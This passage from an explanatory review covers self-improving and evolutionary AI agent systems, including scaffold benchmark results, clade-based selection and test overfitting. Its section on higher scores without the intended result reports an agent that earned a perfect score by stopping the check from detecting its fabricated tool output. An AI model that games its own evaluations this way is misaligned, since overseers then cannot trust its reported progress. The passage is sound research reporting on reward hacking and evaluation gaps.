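*Simple Baselines* found a related problem in agents for competition mathematics. Search methods designed scaffolds, which are sequences of calls to a language model, but every scaffold they chose did worse on test problems than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The researchers had scored each scaffold only three times during selection, which favoured those that did well by chance. After ten rounds of testing, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling performed about equally well.

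Zhang and colleagues also put their evolved scaffolds around other language models.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench scaffold also worked well with other models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older model used in the search. The newer model evidently had skills that the starting scaffold's crude tools kept it from using.

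The Polyglot scaffold barely helped the Claude models. It had evolved with o3-mini, which scored only 14.2% with the starting scaffold, compared with 32.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from fixing problems specific to o3-mini. Each scaffold also improved scores on the other's benchmark. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised o3-mini's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

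### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that performs well does not always produce descendants that perform well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent together with its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks but its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. Selection by clade favours B, even though A has the higher score of its own. The reasoning is the same as in Altenberg's use of Price's equation, where selection helps only if the chosen parents tend to produce exceptional offspring.

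In the original system, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A 2026 successor called Hyperagents also lets the agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in several domains. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a software problem, instead of in a separate search beforehand.

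Better language models may make some of this unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models already do well on current programming tests with simpler scaffolds, but they expect harder tasks to still require external memory, specialised tools and ways of working in parallel.

### Higher scores without the intended result

The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model sometimes described the output of a tool it had never run. The researchers used the search to remove this fault, scoring agents from 0 to 2 by how well they avoided it. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem, because its change stopped the scoring from detecting the fault.

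The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents and given an instruction meant to protect the check. Such cases were more frequent when the code was not hidden. They found this one by reading the agent's changes. A search based only on scores would have ranked this agent above the one that had made real progress.

Selection favours any gap between the score and the aim, because the evaluator cannot tell how a variant earned its points. In symbols:

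score = real quality + gap

Suppose a variant's real quality and the gap between its score and that quality are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points. On average, the gap then accounts for 4² / (2² + 4²), or 80%, of a high scorer's lead. A variant that scores 15 points above average will typically be only 3 points better than average.

A larger search is more likely to find a loophole. If one edit in 500 opens a loophole, the chance of getting at least one is about 15% with 80 edits and about 86% with 1,000. The variant with the loophole is then likely to become a parent, and its children inherit the advantage. This requires no intention to cheat. Feldt's landing programs came to exploit a bug in their simulator in this way.

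A milder form appears when programs fit the tests used to score them. Pelleriti and colleagues retested programs from ten programming contests on cases the search had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they tried. On one contest, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden cases fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve, another evolutionary system, gained 1,606 points on the same problem. Hidden tests reveal programs that fit only the visible cases, though they do not remove every loophole.

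### An object, a scaffold or a model

People can use the 48-product method that AlphaEvolve found, but finding it did not make AlphaEvolve more capable. The next time someone runs the system, its language models will start with the same skills as before, unless a person adds the method to their prompt or tools.

The same is mostly true of AlphaEvolve's engineering results. One evolved rule sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23% and cut their total training time by 1%. The rule makes training faster but doesn't change what the trained model can do.

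With the evolved tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete repairs that it had failed with the starting ones. Whether this is a new capability depends on whether one is judging the whole agent or only the language model inside it. The agent may have gained an ability that the starting agent lacked, even if the model already had the necessary skill. To find out whether the starting agent lacked that ability, researchers would have to give it many attempts at the tasks that only the evolved agent solved.

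Neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the weights of its language model during the search. Novikov and colleagues cite work by Surina and colleagues, who kept training the model by reinforcement learning while evolution was running. The model can then use what it learned from earlier programs when it writes later ones, even if the earlier programs aren't in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose letting agents rewrite the code that trains their model, but they had not tried it, partly because each test would take so much computation.
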